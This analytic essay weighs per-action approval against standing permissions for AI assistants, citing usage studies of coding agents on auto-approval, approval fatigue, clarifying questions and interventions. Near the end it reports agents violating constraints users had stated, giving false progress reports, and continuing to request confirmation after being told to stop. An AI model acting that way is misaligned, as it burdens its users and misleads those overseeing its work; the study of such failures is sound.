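When a rule requires approval, the assistant must ask for it however small its chance of error e is. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every payment over $1,000, and the assistant makes three such payments a day. The principal will still be approving three a day in the tenth year, however well the assistant has learned which ones to propose. If the business grows and the limit stays the same, the number of approvals will rise.

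Learning can still make each approval easier. A well-informed assistant proposes fewer payments that the principal will refuse, and it can summarize each one better. But if the principal has to take real responsibility for a payment, they need time to examine it, so there is a limit to how much learning can shorten each approval.

Approval may also be a weak safeguard even when the principal reads the request carefully. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken them. For example, a principal who would never think of moving all the company's savings through four accounts in one afternoon might approve each transfer separately. If the assistant instead asks what the principal would do, it relies on the principal's own caution rather than on their understanding of its plan.

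The front-loading side's main reply is that people can give permission in advance. A principal might say, "You may reorder office supplies from these three companies, up to $500 a month." One decision then covers hundreds of orders, and the principal remains responsible for them. Employers routinely give human staff spending limits like this.

A standing permission can save a lot of time. Ten approvals a day at 15 seconds each take about 15 hours a year. Writing the permission might take 20 minutes, and four reviews a year might take 10 minutes each, for a total of one hour in the first year. The principal would then give approval at the start, except for the reviews and any orders that fall outside the permission.

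Learning helps an assistant decide which of these permissions to propose. After 40 approvals in a row, it could propose one for the principal to grant or refuse. Proposing a permission is different from inferring it from the pattern of approvals, as in the fast-checkout example from *Always-On Agents*. Forty approvals are strong evidence that the principal will approve the next order, but they don't authorize it.

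A standing permission also raises the problem of new situations again, because someone has to decide whether it covers them. An order for $400 of printer ink fits the words of the permission, but the principal may not have meant to allow it if the office no longer has a printer. The assistant then needs to ask what the permission was meant to cover, and such cases are more likely when the permission is broader.

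Some approvals lose their purpose if the principal gives them in advance. If a company wants two people to look at every large payment, a blanket approval from one of them defeats the rule. The same is true when a principal wants to think again before each message to a former spouse, even if they have always said yes.

A principal can also put an expiry date or a cap on a permission. With a monthly limit of $500, the assistant can spend at most $500 a month on mistaken orders before it has to ask again. If prices rise or the office grows, the assistant will reach the limit sooner and ask more often, until the principal raises the limit.

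## What records of real use show

Programmers who work with AI agents choose between approving each action and giving permission in advance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can switch these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how that choice changes as people gain experience.

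The study drew on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, some from Claude Code and others from agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. For privacy reasons, the researchers had Claude classify the conversations and didn't read them. They could link sessions only in Claude Code, so all their findings about experience come from a single product used mostly for programming.

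### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Users also interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience, in about 5% of turns at around ten sessions and about 9% after many more. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes or asks something, or when the user interrupts.

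Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but it means neither figure measures how well Claude knows the user. Approval requests stop when the user changes a setting, whether or not Claude remembers anything about them. Since everyone starts with manual approval, some of the rise probably comes from people finding the setting they would have preferred from the start.

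Some of the rise could also come from which users stay. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 12 of the 20 and 16 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the auto-approval rate rises from 20% to 43% without any user's trust having grown. Users with that many sessions are certainly unusual. The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

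A change in the user base may already have affected another of the study's measures. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models weren't the only cause. These turns then got somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

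### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to the prompts. So the 93% probably includes some actions that a careful user would have refused.

Suppose each refusal prevents a mistake and each request takes 15 seconds. With 7% of requests refused, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than about three and a half minutes of the user's time. For many commands a mistake would waste less than that, and for a few it would waste far more, so a user who switches off every request saves time on most commands but takes a real risk on the rest.

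The extra interruptions may replace some of the lost refusals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in a typical session the user sends about four prompts and Claude takes about ten actions after each. If half of those 40 actions need approval, a user who checks them all refuses 1.4 per session. Raising the share of auto-approved sessions by 20 percentage points removes about 0.28 refusals from the average session, while the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns adds 0.16 interruptions. On these rough assumptions, interruptions make up for a little over half of the lost refusals. Users can also object after a turn ends, and they may save auto-approval for sessions where little could go wrong.

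An assistant can stop asking for approval while its user still has corrections to make. The user then has to notice problems without being asked.

### Why the agent stops to ask

Clarifying questions bear more directly on the front-loading view. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces a breakdown from Anthropic's study of why Claude Code stops work. The last column below is an interpretation of what each kind of stop is for.

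| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | What it needs from the user |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | What the user meant |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | Permission |

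Only the first and third rows, 48% of the stops, mainly concern what the user wants. If perfect knowledge of the user's preferences removed all of those stops and no others, slightly more than half would remain. The true share could be higher, because some choices between approaches depend on technical facts that the user knows. It could also be lower, because an agent that remembered where a user keeps test results would have less reason to ask for them.

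People most often interrupt Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions come when Claude is slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% are to change the requirements partway through.

Accounts of the study differ on what Claude does "more than twice as often". Anthropic makes two compatible comparisons, both about the most complex tasks. In its summary, Anthropic says that Claude stops to ask on these tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. In the main text, Anthropic says that Claude asks on them more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that on the most complex goals Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, which fits the first comparison.

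The second comparison matters more here because, if harder tasks bring more questions, a principal who keeps handing over harder work may get as many questions as before, even from an assistant that is learning. But the data compare different tasks at one time, not one user's tasks over the years. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

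Other kinds of involvement fall as tasks get harder. Among customers' own agents, a person was involved in some form in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one. On harder tasks, then, people may answer more questions but approve a smaller share of actions.

Claude appears to ask much less often in independent logs than these figures imply. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to make their logs public. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. That figure covers tasks of every difficulty, and these programmers are early adopters who work on public projects, so it doesn't contradict the higher rate on Anthropic's most complex tasks. Still, there is no single accepted figure for how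 often even this agent asks.

### Fewer interventions on harder work

The best evidence that people need to step in less comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar trend over the preceding six months. The number of times a person wrote to Claude in a session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the complexity of the work rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. The longest run of actions Claude took without human input grew from about 10 to 21.

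Easier work could explain the auto-approval rate, but it can't explain these figures. However, they are averages over many people's sessions between August and December, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both came out. A model that is better at programming needs less help from every user, including those it has never worked with.

These figures are also counts per session, so if staff ran more than 1.64 times as many sessions in December as in August, their total number of interventions went up. Neither set of figures includes the number of sessions per person.

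Anthropic's interviews suggest that the staff were learning too. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Another described a "cold start problem" in which Claude doesn't know what the engineer knows about the team's code, and explaining it can take longer than doing the work. In those cases the engineer works alone, so Claude asks nothing. An assistant that remembered the explanation would be given more of this work, and might ask more questions as a result.

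### What people still decide

A newer paper from Anthropic, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change.

Claude also did more per prompt for people who knew their subject, taking about 12 actions in sessions with experts and about five in sessions with novices. Some of that gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the model and several other factors, each step up a five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from the bottom of the scale to the top.

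The classifier rated people as experts partly because they gave precise directions. A principal who says exactly what a script must do leaves the assistant less to ask about, but still supplies the information, in the instructions instead of in answers. If principals developed this habit over months of use, the assistant would ask fewer questions because they had learned how to brief it.

The work also changed during the study. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers analyse about 250,000 conversations with Claude. A Stanford group found that more than half involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo, and that people set the direction in nearly three quarters. Both results cover only April and May, so they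 can't show whether either share is rising. But they count against the idea that people hold back important work until an assistant has slowly earned their trust.

### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures length by how long the task takes a human expert, not by how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, added in August 2025, and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, added that December. Baumann and colleagues cite reports of 12 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

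This growth is rapid, but METR's tasks have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, so an agent should have little reason to ask about anyone's preferences. METR compares the agent to a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. The trend shows that agents can do longer jobs once someone has specified them, but it does not measure how much the principal has to specify. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

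OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The tasks came from about six months of actual work by OpenAI's research staff, and an AI classifier judged the outcomes. Success rates rose over the period, but agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. The intervention figure doesn't separate answers to questions from corrections or changes of plan, and some interventions may have been unnecessary.

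Suppose that interventions come at a constant rate, that the typical task in this group takes six hours, and that exactly half the tasks have at least one intervention. Interventions would then come about once every nine hours of work, measured in human time. A 40-hour job would have four or five, and only about one such job in a hundred would have none. If better agents halved the rate and researchers gave them jobs twice as long, the number of interventions per job would stay the same.

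The number of interventions per researcher may even have risen. Before June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 hours for every hour a researcher worked. Each researcher was therefore intervening more often, unless interventions per hour of agent time fell by more than two thirds over the summer. OpenAI doesn't report that rate, and it could have fallen a lot, since much of the added time may come from agents that work for other agents or monitor experiments.

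### Corrections outnumber questions

In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. That is about 15 objections for every clarifying question that Claude Code asked, so counting only the questions can miss much of the feedback that users give. Many of these objections have nothing to do with preferences, such as a report that the program crashes. The interruption rate stayed stable over the months of the study, whereas in Anthropic's data it rose with each user's experience. Both findings can be true if new users keep arriving.

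Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined what developers objected to. They used an AI model to find 16,118 cases where developers visibly objected to something an agent had done, in 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. About a quarter of those sessions come from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies' data partly overlap.

In 27% of cases, the agent misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of these, the developer's request had left out something important, so a clarifying question might have prevented the misreading. These make up about 12% of all cases. In 38% of cases, the agent violated a constraint that the developer had stated outright. A question would hardly have helped there, because the agent already had the answer. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had repeatedly told them to stop.

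This fits neither the front-loading view nor the recurrence view well, since both assume that an assistant acts on what its principal has told it. If an agent ignores its instructions, the principal has to keep correcting it even when the preferences are simple and never change. Better training may fix this defect in current agents, but until then it inflates any count of corrections.

The rate of these cases fell over time, but broken constraints and false progress reports made up a growing share of them. Problems also persisted from one session to the next in the same project. Tang and colleagues followed projects instead of people, and a project can have several developers and switch agents, so this isn't a direct test of whether an assistant learns its user. They also report that the log shows a resolution in only 9% of cases, and that 91% of those resolutions needed an explicit correction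 from the developer. That figure is high partly because the study finds cases by looking for objections.

### Following the same user

None of these studies counts the questions an assistant asks the same person over many sessions. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* covers about 235,000 people, with an average of 1.7 sessions each. Research on methods for asking better questions has the same gap. *CONTRA* (2026) helps coding agents decide which questions are worth a developer's time, but leaves the effects over longer development sessions to future work.

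A limited search found no such study, but it did not cover usage data from GitHub, Cursor, Google or Microsoft, so one may exist. The closest evidence on how often assistants ask questions comes from tests with simulated users, such as the one in which phone agents asked less when they could see more of a user's history.

Anthropic probably already has the data to show whether Claude Code asks users fewer clarifying questions as they gain experience with it. It can link a user's sessions, and it has published figures on approvals and interruptions by the number of sessions a user has had. But it has published figures on clarifying questions only by task complexity.
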